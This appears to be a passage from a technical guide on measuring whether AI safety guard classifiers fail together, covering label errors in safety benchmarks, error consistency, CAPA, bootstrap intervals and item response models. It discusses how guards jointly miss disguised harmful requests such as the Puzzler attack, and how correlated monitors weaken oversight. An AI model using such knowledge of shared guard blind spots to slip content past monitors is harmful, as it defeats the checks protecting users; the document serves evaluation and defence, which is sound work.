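Models helped label the test set for the multilingual guard PolyGuard. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o label WildGuard's English data. Where the two models disagreed, they used the dataset's existing safe-or-unsafe labels and a third model, Llama-3.1-405B, to decide. They then copied the labels to translations in both the training set and the test set. GPT-4o alone labeled the real conversations they added to the training set.

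Several of the guards they tested are therefore closely connected to how the labels were made. PolyGuard was trained on labels made by the same procedure. Llama Guard 3 helped produce the test labels and was then tested on them. Its disagreements with GPT-4o were resolved by a third model from the Llama-3.1 family, from which Llama Guard 3 also descends. This third model leaned toward finding violations, so the final labels in the training data contain more violations than either of the first two models had marked. If the same happened in the test data, the wrong labels would mostly be on harmless prompts, as in the invented example.

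The test set has about 29,000 items, roughly 1,700 in each of 17 languages. A wrong English label carries over to the item's translations, so it can produce 17 joint failures. An analyst should treat all translations of one original as a single cluster.

Kumar and colleagues also had three annotators check each of 50 items per language. The annotators' agreement on safety was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The majority verdicts on an original and its translation matched much better, at 0.94. Neither number measures how often the models' labels were right.

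Few studies directly measure how a labeling model favors its relatives, but one comparison in Kumar and colleagues comes fairly close. They tested guards on XSafety, a set of prompts designed to test chat models, and had to add the safety labels automatically. They report scores against two versions of the labels, one named for Llama Guard and the other for Aegis. On the English prompts, Llama Guard 2 and 3 each scored about three F1 points lower on the Aegis version than on the Llama Guard version, while all nine other systems scored higher on the Aegis version. That fits the idea that labels favor guards built around the same policy. The Aegis guard is a fine-tuned Llama Guard, yet it too scored higher on the Aegis version, so a shared policy may matter more here than a shared base model. The evidence is thin, because the difference is small and, on the English prompts of another benchmark,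 MultiJail, each system's score was nearly the same under both versions.

Kumar and colleagues found a larger gap when they varied the training data. The Qwen-based PolyGuard averaged an F1 of 85 on the PolyGuard test set after training only on translated data, and 65 after training only on the conversations that GPT-4o had labeled. The two versions scored the same on a group of other multilingual benchmarks. This pattern could arise from learning the quirks of a labeling procedure or from learning the kind of prompt in the test set, since the two training sets differ in both. An experiment could separate these explanations by training guards on the same prompts with labels from different models, then scoring each guard against each model's labels.

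A developer can avoid the conflict by using model-written labels for training and independent ones for testing. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write the harm-category and attack-type labels for training their small guard, and they state that their main test benchmarks are independent of those labels. The guard's predicted harm category feeds into its final verdict, so the guard would probably have scored too high on a test set labeled by GPT-4.1.

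### Audits of safety benchmarks

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) audited samples from existing safety benchmarks while evaluating their guard of the same name. The guard uses one language model to argue that a response is unsafe and another to argue that it is safe, both citing a written policy, and a third to decide. When CourtGuard's verdict differed from the recorded label, three human auditors reviewed the item, and the researchers reversed the label only if all three agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They reversed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in their sample from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses, and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in their sample from ToxicChat, which contains real conversations between users and AI systems.

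These percentages do not estimate how many of the benchmarks' labels are wrong. The auditors reviewed only items on which CourtGuard's verdict differed from the label, so they could not find wrong labels that CourtGuard had reproduced, and requiring unanimity would also lower the count. But they saw CourtGuard's argument, which may have swayed them. Every reversal also improves CourtGuard's score, because it makes the label match CourtGuard's verdict. The accuracy of one version rose from 75% to 89% on BeaverTails and from 72% to 86% on ToxicChat, about as much as the share of labels reversed.

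The audit is more useful as evidence about other guards. Llama Guard 3's accuracy on the BeaverTails sample rose from 53% to 65% after the reversals, so it had already given the auditors' answer on 20 of the 22 items. WildGuard's rose from 80% to 89%, so it had done the same on 18. The two guards have different base models, yet under the original labels they must have had at least 16 joint failures on these 22 items. For ToxicChat, the same arithmetic gives at least 26 joint failures on 39 items. If the auditors were right, all of these were joint successes. Of WildGuard's 30 recorded failures in the whole BeaverTails sample, 18 were on items whose labels the researchers reversed.

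Across the 1,785 items in the audit, the number labeled unsafe fell from 817 to 799, so more labels changed from unsafe to safe than the reverse. An analyst using the original labels would therefore have counted some harmless items as misses.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports a smaller check that avoids the selection problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, models from different vendors, relabeled 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, without seeing the recorded labels. Their agreement with those labels, corrected for chance by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87. In a sample with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, these values correspond to 8 and 10 disagreements. The models' agreement with each other was 0.92, or 6 disagreements, so both disagreed with the recorded label on the same 6 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared disagreements would be about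 half an item.

If the recorded labels are treated as correct, these two models have a φ of 0.65, as high as the related pair in the invented example. Four of the six items come from the Aegis data, where one model disagreed with the labels on 4 of 25 items and the other on 5, but the models disagreed with each other on only one. Either wrong labels or mistakes shared by both models would explain this. No people took part in the check, so it can identify suspicious items but cannot determine whether their labels are wrong, and 25 items are too few to estimate a label error rate for Aegis.

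### Different policies and real ambiguity

Suleymanov and colleagues caution that many of their label reversals reflect a borderline case or a difference between the benchmark's policy and theirs, rather than a labeling mistake. In one example, a response explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. A benchmark had labeled it safe, but they count it as unsafe because their policy forbids false information that may cause public harm. The original label would be right under a policy that covers only violence, crime and hate.

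Two guards built for the same narrow policy will both miss harms outside it, even if they have different base models, and this can look like a lineage effect. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, covers four types of harm. In Hu's tests, its 9-billion-parameter version missed half of the harmful items, including most of those from BeaverTails, which has a much broader list of harms. Whether to count shared misses of this kind depends on the purpose. An operator who needs protection against fraud should count them, because the operator is exposed whenever both guards miss fraud. A researcher who wants to know whether guards inherit blind spots from a base model should leave out items that either guard's policy does not cover.

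Ambiguity is a separate problem, because competent people can apply the same policy and reach different verdicts. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label 850 responses to nine types of prompt, most of which were attacks. The annotators were unanimous on 88% of responses, averaged across the types, but on only 64% for Puzzler, an attack that conveys a harmful request through indirect clues. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 16% of the Puzzler responses that most annotators labeled unsafe.

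Label errors are therefore probably more common on hard items, contrary to the assumption behind the random-error formula. They can also hide joint failures. If a disguised harmful request fools the annotators and two guards, all of them call it safe, and the table counts both guards as correct. Wrong labels inflate φ when the guards correctly classify items that misled the annotators, but can deflate it when the guards make the same mistake as the annotators.

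Some developers avoid borderline items. Hu dropped every item with a score of 3 from ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups that people scored for toxicity from 1 to 5. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the results don't measure how guards behave on borderline content.

### How to relabel a test set

Relabeling every test item is safest but usually too expensive. A good compromise is to relabel a random sample plus every item that most of the classifiers misclassify.

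Suppose the panel for the invented test set has nine guards, each from a different lineage. At least five of them are almost certain to fail together on each of the 50 mislabeled prompts, and at least five fail on about half of the 150 hard prompts and almost none of the easy ones. The majority rule therefore selects about 125 prompts, of which 40% are mislabeled, compared with 5% of the whole set. If several guards share a lineage, the analyst should give each lineage one vote, or the largest lineage's votes will determine which prompts are reviewed.

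The random sample can catch errors that the majority rule cannot, such as prompts where most guards make the same mistake as the label. It also gives an estimate of the overall error rate. A sample of 200 prompts would contain about 10 of the 50 mislabeled ones, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. The sample shares about 25 prompts with the set flagged by the majority rule, so about 300 prompts need relabeling in total.

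At least three annotators should label each item independently, using a written policy. They should see neither the recorded label nor any guard's output, and the analyst should mix the two sets so that the annotators can't tell which items the guards failed. The form needs an option besides "safe" and "unsafe" for items the policy does not settle. If a model helps with the labeling, it should share no lineage with any guard on the panel.

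Analysts should report both how often the annotators were unanimous and a chance-corrected agreement score such as kappa. In the labels that Suleymanov and colleagues collected for one attack, the annotators were unanimous on 92% of responses, but their kappa was 0.53. Chance-corrected scores can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items belong to one class.

If the annotators agree that a label is wrong, the analyst corrects it and moves the item to the other part of the table. The 50 mislabeled prompts in the example would move to the safe part, where each guard has a false alarm rate of 5%. The analyst should leave items that remain in dispute out of the main analysis, then repeat it with them included, once under each possible label. If the lineage effect keeps its sign and rough size, the disputed items have little influence on the result. Otherwise the result depends on how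 people read the policy, and the analyst should say so.

Deleting every item that the whole panel fails, on the assumption that its label is wrong, is a poor substitute for the steps above because it also removes hard items with correct labels. In the example, with a panel of four guards, two from each of two lineages, this rule would delete about 41 of the 50 mislabeled prompts, but also about 17 hard, unsafe prompts that all four guards missed. Those 17 are the prompts an operator most needs to know about. φ would fall to 0.24 for unrelated pairs and 0.43 for related ones, below the values of 0.35 and 0.52 that correct labels give.

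The difference in joint failures between related and unrelated pairs would remain, because the rule removes the same items from every pair. But if all four guards share one lineage, the panel has no unrelated pairs to compare, and the rule deletes about 31 real joint misses out of the 51 that a related pair has. Because the rule removes more shared blind spots when the guards are more closely related, items that all of them miss are worth rereading but should not be deleted on that basis alone.

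### Bounds when nobody can relabel

When the items are confidential or the annotators are unavailable, the analyst can still calculate the largest share of wrong labels, η, that is consistent with the data. If labeling errors are random, the recorded joint failure rate of any pair must be at least η(1 − μ1 − μ2), so the pair with the fewest joint failures sets the upper limit on η. For the earlier example of two classifiers with recorded failure rates of 9.5% and a joint rate of 4.75%, η can be at most about 5.2%. As η rises from zero to that limit, the true φ falls from 0.45 to slightly below zero. Without better information about the labels, the recorded φ of such a pair is almost no evidence of whether the classifiers' errors are related.

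This limit does not hold if the classifiers descend from the model that wrote the labels. They can match all of its labels, including the wrong ones, and so have no recorded failures however many labels are wrong.

The analyst can calculate the worst case for the lineage effect without assuming that label errors are random. For each item, the analyst works out how reversing the label would change the difference in joint failures between the related and unrelated pairs, then adds up the largest changes for as many labels as might plausibly be wrong. With one pair of each kind, reversing one label can change the difference by at most two, which happens when the related guards both disagree with the recorded label and the unrelated guards both match it. The reversal then removes a joint failure from the related pair and adds one to the unrelated pair. Seven such labels, or 0.7% of the invented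 test set, would be enough to cancel a lineage effect of 13.5 joint failures. Random errors would not cancel the effect on average, but errors in labels written by a model that shares lineage with the unrelated guards could.

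## What chance-adjusted similarity scores correct for

Accurate classifiers often agree simply because they are usually right. If two classifiers are each right on 90% of items and their failures are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results match on 82%. If each were right on only half the items, their results would match on 50%. Chance-adjusted similarity scores subtract this expected agreement, but not the agreement that arises because some items are harder than others.

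### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. It needs only the failure table. Let c_obs be the share of items on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and let c_exp be the share that independence would give. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂,

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

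error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

One chance-adjusted similarity score is Cohen's kappa, computed on whether each classifier is right rather than on the labels it outputs. A score of 0 means that the classifiers are both right or both wrong as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and a score of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items.

Error consistency is closely related to φ. Written with the failure rates p₁ and p₂ and the joint failure rate J, it equals

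2(J − p₁p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)).

If both classifiers fail at the same rate p, error consistency simplifies to (J − p²)/(p(1 − p)), which is φ. If the rates differ, error consistency is closer to zero than φ, unless both measures are zero.

### CAPA

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, to include both. The formula has the same form, with new definitions of the two terms:

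c_obs = the average over items of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o), summed over the answer options o

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average over items of 1/(k − 1).

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models assign to option o, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they assign to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The observed term is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected term assumes that a wrong model is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong options. If only the final answers are available, the analyst gives the chosen option a probability of 1.

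For a small example, suppose two guards must assign each of ten unsafe prompts to one of four categories: safe, violence, fraud or self-harm.

| Prompts | Recorded category | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Violence, fraud or self-harm | Correct | Correct |
| 7 | Fraud | Safe | Safe |
| 8 | Violence | Self-harm | Safe |
| 9 | Self-harm | Violence | Self-harm |
| 10 | Fraud | Fraud | Safe |

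Each guard is right on seven of the ten prompts. They are both right or both wrong on eight. If their errors were independent, we would expect this on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of prompts, so error consistency is (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.52. CAPA counts how often the guards give the same answer, which happens on seven prompts because they make different mistakes on prompt 8. The share expected by chance is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52%, so CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.38.

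Taking into account the probabilities that models give their choices can lower the score further. In an example by Goel and colleagues, two models each answer two questions with two options. Both choose the first option each time, which is right once and wrong once, so error consistency is 1. But CAPA is only 0.21 when one model gives its choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.6.

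### Agreement on the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler score for multiple-choice tests. Of the questions that two models both get wrong, it is the share on which they give the same wrong answer. In the table above, both guards are wrong on prompts 7 and 8 and give the same wrong answer on one of them, so the score is 0.5.

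Each question in the results from Stanford's Helm leaderboard has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would score 1/3. Across 71 models, the average pair scored 0.60. In the results from a Hugging Face leaderboard, most questions had ten options, and the average pair among 349 models scored 0.42, against a random baseline of 0.13.

The score counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't rise merely because hard questions make models fail together more often. But the baseline assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. Suppose that on every question one wrong option gets 80% of the wrong answers and the other two get 10% each. Two unrelated models that both answered wrongly would then choose the same option 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 66% of the time, more than the average on Helm. The most extreme pair, Google's text-unicorn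 and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave identical answers on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Popular wrong options are a less plausible explanation for agreement that high, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for wrong options that many models choose. They estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide from the other models in their panel of 38. But if some of those models are related to the pair under study, this baseline will include part of the lineage effect. Tieman and Markou still estimate how often both models should be wrong from each model's overall error rate, which ignores differences in difficulty between questions.

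### Why item difficulty stays in the score

Error consistency and CAPA both compare a pair with independent models, but their definition of independence is narrow. Goel and colleagues describe an independent model as one that is correct on a random subset of the items, with every item equally likely to be in it. In the notation of the Eckhardt–Lee model, θ(x) is the same for every item. If θ(x) varies, unrelated classifiers drawn from one population, all with the same failure rate, have an average error consistency of

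Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])).

In the invented test set, the failure rates are equal, so error consistency equals the φ values already given. An unrelated pair scores 0.35 on the 950 correctly labeled prompts and 0.53 on all 1,000. The correction for accuracy works as intended, but the remaining score comes entirely from difficulty and wrong labels.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to interpret the score when two classifiers are equally accurate. If one copies the other's result on a random share of items and otherwise succeeds or fails independently, error consistency equals the share copied. This makes the size of a score easier to understand, but the score isn't evidence of copying. The unrelated pair, for example, scores as if one guard had copied 53% of the other's results.

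Using probabilities does not remove the effect of item difficulty either. If each item has two options, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the two guards assign to its recorded label, CAPA's numerator equals 2Cov(q₁, q₂). This is twice the covariance in the Littlewood–Miller formula if each guard draws its verdict at random from its probabilities. A disguised request that lowers both guards' confidence in the correct label raises the score, even if different developers built them. Because CAPA does not adjust for question difficulty, Goel and colleagues checked separately whether it could explain their results.

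The first results with error consistency show that a high score is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Networks with the same type of architecture scored higher on average, but the highest score, 0.79, was between two networks of different types, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people scored 0.33 with one another and only 0.07 with the network ResNet-50, so the images that were hard for the networks were mostly not the ones people found hard. The high scores among networks have at least two possible explanations. Some images may be hard for any network of this kind, or the networks may share weaknesses because they learned from the same photographs.

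### Items that every model solves or fails

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, investigated why very different networks make similar errors. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then variants that usually differed from it in one respect, such as the starting weights, the order of the training images or the architecture. They also trained two networks on separate halves of the training images. The networks had similar accuracies, averaging about 69%, and error consistency was about 0.7 whatever the researchers changed.

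Across thirteen of these networks, 48.2% of the 50,000 test images were "trivial" (every network classified them correctly) and 14.3% were "impossible" (every network misclassified them), leaving only 37.5% on which the networks differed. In a second panel of eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including one trained on images paired with text, 46.0% of the images were still trivial and 11.5% impossible. However, Meding and colleagues allowed one exception per image for this panel.

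The trivial and impossible images alone are enough to produce a high score. If each of the thirteen networks were 69% accurate and they failed independently, at equal rates, on all the in-between images, error consistency would still be about 0.57. When the researchers removed both groups from the test set, without changing the trained networks, the scores fell sharply and in many cases approached zero. This revealed differences between models that were not visible on the full test set. Known label errors accounted for only a small part of the impossible images.

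The same filter only partly solves the problem in the invented test set. With a panel of thirteen guards, two of them related, it would remove about 615 easy prompts and 26 mislabeled ones. Average error consistency would fall from 0.53 to 0.28 for unrelated pairs and from 0.65 to 0.46 for the related pair. The gap would widen from 0.11 to 0.17, but unrelated guards would still score well above zero because the remaining prompts differ in difficulty.

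The filter can also distort the score because it selects items based on the results under study. With two classifiers, it would leave only disagreements. With four that each fail independently on half the items, it would lower the expected score from 0 to −0.14. The distortion is small for panels the size of those Meding and colleagues used. However, all thirteen networks were trained on ImageNet photographs, so an image may be impossible for them because of a gap in ImageNet. Removing that image would then remove part of the lineage effect along with the difficulty.

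### What safe-or-unsafe outputs leave out

A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can be wrong in just one way on each item. Two wrong answers to the same item are therefore always identical, so the score of Kim and colleagues is 1 for every pair with at least one joint failure. CAPA also loses its advantage over error consistency if only the final verdicts are available. With two options, 1/(k − 1) is 1, so both of CAPA's terms then reduce to those of error consistency.

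All the recorded categories in the ten-prompt table are unsafe. If the guards reported only "safe" or "unsafe", guard A would miss just prompt 7, because it still flags the other two prompts it gets wrong, but for the wrong harm. Guard B would miss prompts 7, 8 and 10. Error consistency and CAPA would both be 0.41.

Many guards name a hazard category when they flag something, which can restore some of the lost information, mainly for false alarms. If two guards flag a harmless question about how to kill a computer process, it helps to know whether both call it violence or one calls it cybercrime. But when both guards miss a hazard, they output "safe" and name no category, so categories give no information about the failures that matter most for safety. Guards also use different hazard lists, which the analyst has to map to a common one, and related guards may agree on a category only because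 they inherited the same list.

CAPA can overstate similarity on hazard categories because its expected term spreads wrong answers evenly over the options, while the most common wrong answer on unsafe prompts is likely to be "safe". Suppose two guard models with fourteen hazard categories each fail independently on half of a set of unsafe prompts, always by answering "safe". Their CAPA would be 0.32 instead of 0. Goel and colleagues suggest a variant that uses how often a model chooses each category, which would reduce this problem.

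Probabilities are more useful for studying misses because they distinguish a guard that narrowly missed a prompt from one that rated it safe with high confidence. However, CAPA scores depend on confidence as well as similarity. In the earlier two-question example, the more confident model would score only 0.49 when compared with itself. Two identical guards score 1 only if all their probabilities are 0 or 1, so a related pair of less confident guards could score lower than an unrelated pair of confident ones.

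A rank correlation avoids part of this problem. The analyst ranks the unsafe prompts by each guard's score and correlates the two rankings, then does the same for the safe prompts. This requires no threshold and is unaffected if one guard's scores are systematically higher. It doesn't remove the effect of item difficulty, since plainly harmful prompts tend to rank high for every guard. It also works poorly if a guard gives nearly every prompt a score close to 0 or 1, and it can't be computed if the vendor provides only verdicts.

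If people have rated the items on a scale, the analyst can instead correlate the models' deviations from the human ratings. Kim and colleagues did this for 20 language models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. But this method reintroduces label noise, because any error in a human rating enters both models' deviations. If the two models' errors and the human errors are all independent and have equal variance, the deviations will still have a correlation of 0.5.

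If a guard's output varies, running it repeatedly on the same prompt also gives an estimate of how often it misses that prompt, even if the vendor hides its probabilities. Repeated runs add no information if the output is always the same. Tieman and Markou ran each model five times on every question and compared all 25 combinations of runs for each pair of models.

### Unequal failure rates and matched thresholds

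φ cannot reach 1 if two guards fail at different rates, because the weaker guard must fail alone on some items. If p₁ is the lower rate, the highest possible φ is

√(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))),

which gives the ceiling of 0.46 mentioned earlier for failure rates of 5% and 20%. The ceiling on error consistency is lower still, at 0.35. If one classifier makes no errors at all, error consistency is 0 however many the other makes, as Klein and colleagues point out.

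This can create a false lineage effect. Klein and colleagues found that in a well-known comparison of people with image-recognition networks, the people's accuracies were closer to one another than to the networks', so scores between people had a higher possible maximum. Similarly, if related guards have similar failure rates and unrelated guards do not, the related pairs will tend to score higher even if lineage has no effect on which items they fail.

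Dividing φ by its ceiling makes a pair of guards look perfectly correlated whenever the better guard fails only on items that the worse one also fails, a pattern that difficulty alone can produce. If the guards provide scores, it is better to choose thresholds that equalize their failure rates. To study misses, the analyst sets each guard's threshold so that it misses, say, 10% of the unsafe items. To study false alarms, the analyst chooses new thresholds that equalize the false alarm rates on safe items, because one threshold per guard usually cannot equalize both rates.

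All the pairs in a comparison should have the same matched rate, because φ changes with the threshold. Suppose two guards' scores on unsafe prompts follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. If the thresholds are set so that each guard misses 50% of the prompts, φ is 0.41. It falls to 0.32 at a 10% miss rate and 0.18 at 1%, although the relationship between the scores is the same. Repeating the comparison at several matched rates shows whether the result depends on the threshold.

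Matching the guards' failure rates requires corrected labels, since wrong labels can make equally good guards appear to fail at different rates. Matching also compares the guards at settings that an operator may not use. An operator who wants to know how many unsafe prompts will pass both guards should measure joint misses at the thresholds in use.

### Confidence intervals

Researchers often reported error consistency without a measure of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score each time. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form a confidence interval. The method also works for CAPA.

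In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true score of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and wider if the classifiers were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When they reanalyzed a benchmark of 52 image models, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, but good guards often exceed that limit on ordinary test sets. If two guards each fail on 20 of 1,000 items, one more joint failure raises the score by 0.05 when their failure rates stay the same.

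Even 1,000 items may not be enough to detect a lineage effect. By a standard large-sample approximation, the invented test set would typically give an interval of 0.46 to 0.61 for an unrelated pair and 0.58 to 0.72 for a related one. Although these intervals overlap, the relevant interval is the one for the difference between the scores, calculated by recomputing both scores on each resampled set of items. It would run from about 0.02 to 0.21, which barely excludes zero.

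The calculation treats the items as independent. If the test set contains translations of one prompt or many prompts with the same disguise, the analyst should resample whole groups of related prompts, which will usually widen the interval. Resampling items also doesn't measure how the result would change with other guards. Tieman and Markou resample models instead, because a model's peculiarities affect every pair that includes it.

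Klein and colleagues also provide a significance test, which calculates how often two independent classifiers with the observed accuracies would produce a score at least as far from zero as the observed one. The test assumes that all items are equally hard. A small p-value is therefore evidence against coincidence, but not against item difficulty or label noise as explanations. The similarity of the unrelated pair in the invented example would easily be statistically significant.

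### Which score to use

The choice depends on what the guards output and what the analyst wants to know.

| Available output | Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | How many unsafe prompts will pass both guards? | Joint miss rate at the thresholds in use |
| Safe or unsafe | Do related guards fail together more than unrelated ones? | Difference in joint failure rates between pairs with equal failure rates |
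| Safe or unsafe | How strongly do one pair's failures coincide? | φ or error consistency, with both failure rates |
| Hazard categories | Do two guards raise the same false alarms? | Share of joint false alarms with the same category, compared with other pairs |
| Scores | Do two guards find the same prompts difficult? | Rank correlation, separately for safe and unsafe items |
| Probabilities over several options | How similar are the models' answers overall? | CAPA |

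For guards with binary outputs, φ and error consistency are nearly interchangeable when the two guards' failure rates match, so reporting both adds little. CAPA is more informative for multiple-choice tests, where models can be wrong in different ways. When testing for shared lineage, the choice of score matters less than the choice of baseline, which can be either the score of unrelated pairs with the same failure rates or the score that a model of item difficulty predicts.

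## Estimating item difficulty with item response models

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each test item and the ability of each respondent from one table of right and wrong answers. Educational testers developed it for exams. Applied to guards, it predicts how often two guards should fail together, given their abilities and the items' difficulty. Joint failures beyond that prediction may come from shared lineage, although errors in the model can also produce them.

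### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version, called the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each guard j an ability uⱼ and each item i a difficulty bᵢ:

logit P(guard j fails on item i) = bᵢ − uⱼ.

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Psychometric texts usually write ability as θ, but here θ(x) is the difficulty function. A guard fails on an item 50% of the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 27% when its ability is one unit higher, and 12% when it is two units higher.

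The two-parameter model adds a discrimination aᵢ for each item:

logit P(guard j fails on item i) = aᵢ(bᵢ − uⱼ).

An item with higher discrimination separates strong guards from weak ones more sharply. This helps with the earlier example, in which weak and strong lineages seemed to have their own blind spots only because the gap between their failure rates was larger on hard prompts. On the logit scale, the gap is 1.1 on easy prompts (failure rates of 3% and 1%) and 1.7 on hard ones (70% and 30%). The Rasch model requires these gaps to be equal, so it leaves a small part of the difference unexplained. The two-parameter model fits all four rates exactly if the hard prompts have about 1.5 times the discrimination of the easy ones.

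Both models assume that once ability and difficulty are known, one guard's failure on an item gives no information about whether another guard fails on it. This assumption, which psychometricians call local independence, is the Eckhardt–Lee assumption with differences in ability added. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that such a model attributes the correlation between two AI systems' results on a task to the task's difficulty. The model can therefore serve as a null model of how guards would behave if only ability and difficulty linked their failures.

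Item response models give a mislabeled item a very high difficulty. In the invented test set, every guard has a recorded failure rate of 95% on the 50 mislabeled prompts, so the difficulty of these prompts is about 2.9 units above the guards' ability. The model then predicts the joint failures on these prompts, even if the analyst doesn't know that the labels are wrong. In real data, better guards are more likely to answer a mislabeled item correctly and be marked wrong, so the item's discrimination may be negative. Items with negative discrimination are good candidates for relabeling. The adjustment fails if one lineage tends to repeat the labeler's mistakes, because the mislabeled items are then easy for that lineage and hard for others.

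As with φ, the analyst should treat the safe and unsafe parts of the failure table separately, because a single ability parameter cannot describe both misses and false alarms.

### Residual correlation

A residual is a guard's result on an item (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) minus the failure probability that the model predicts. The residual correlation of two guards is the correlation between their residuals across items. In this example, three guards of equal ability label eight unsafe prompts.

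| Prompt | Predicted failure probability | A, B, C fail? | Residual A | Residual B | Residual C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
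| 8 | 0.9 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

Each guard fails on four prompts. A and B fail together on three of them, as do A and C, so φ is 0.5 for both pairs. To get the residual correlation, the analyst multiplies the two residuals in each row, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The result is 0.44/√(1.04 × 1.84) = 0.32 for A and B, and 0.04/1.04 = 0.04 for A and C. A and C both fail on the two hardest prompts, where the model predicts that almost every guard will fail. Two of the three joint failures of A and B are on prompts of medium difficulty, where the model predicts fewer failures.

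Each guard's residuals in the table add up to zero. If they did not, the analyst would first subtract the guard's average residual, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) does. This removes the guard's average prediction error but leaves any errors in the predictions for particular items.

If the analyst knew the true difficulty of all 1,000 prompts in the invented test set, the expected residual correlation would be 0 for an unrelated pair and 0.24 for a related one. Their φ values are 0.53 and 0.65. Without the mislabeled prompts, the residual correlations would be 0 and 0.25, so wrong labels hardly affect them. Multiplying the residual covariance by the number of items gives the number of joint failures beyond the model's prediction, which is 0 for the unrelated pair and 13.5 for the related one. These results are correct, but in practice the analyst has to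 estimate the difficulties they depend on.

### Adding lineage to the model

Instead of looking for lineage in the residuals, the analyst can include it in the model:

logit P(guard j fails on item i) = cⱼ + bᵢ + wᵢL.

Here cⱼ is the classifier effect, which is higher for weaker guards, and bᵢ is the item effect. The item-by-lineage effect wᵢL is the extra difficulty of item i for guard j's lineage L. The item-by-lineage effects average zero, and their variance τ² is the lineage effect on the logit scale. If τ² is zero, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. A lineage that is equally weak on all items doesn't raise τ², because the classifier effects already account for its weakness.

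On the hard prompts of the invented test set, a guard's failure probability is 0.8 or 0.2, so the item-by-lineage effect is +1.39 or −1.39 and its variance, τ², is 1.92. On the easy and mislabeled prompts, τ² is zero. A single τ² fitted to the whole set would fall between these values, so it is better to estimate τ² separately for each kind of prompt, provided the analyst chooses the kinds before looking at the failures.

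The same τ² can correspond to very different numbers of joint failures. A shift of ±1.39 adds 9 joint failures per 100 prompts if the typical failure rate is 50%, but only about 0.1 if it is 2%. Analysts should therefore use the fitted model to simulate related and unrelated pairs and report the difference in joint failures along with τ².

This model closely resembles the testlet models of educational testing. A testlet is a group of questions about the same material, such as a reading passage. A student who misunderstands the passage may get several of the questions wrong, so the model adds an effect for each combination of student and passage. Here, the guards of one lineage correspond to the questions about one passage, and the items correspond to the students. Test prompts can also form groups, such as prompts that share a disguise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*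 adds an effect for each family of tasks because results within a family are correlated. An analyst whose prompts share disguises should similarly add an effect for each disguise and for each combination of disguise and lineage.

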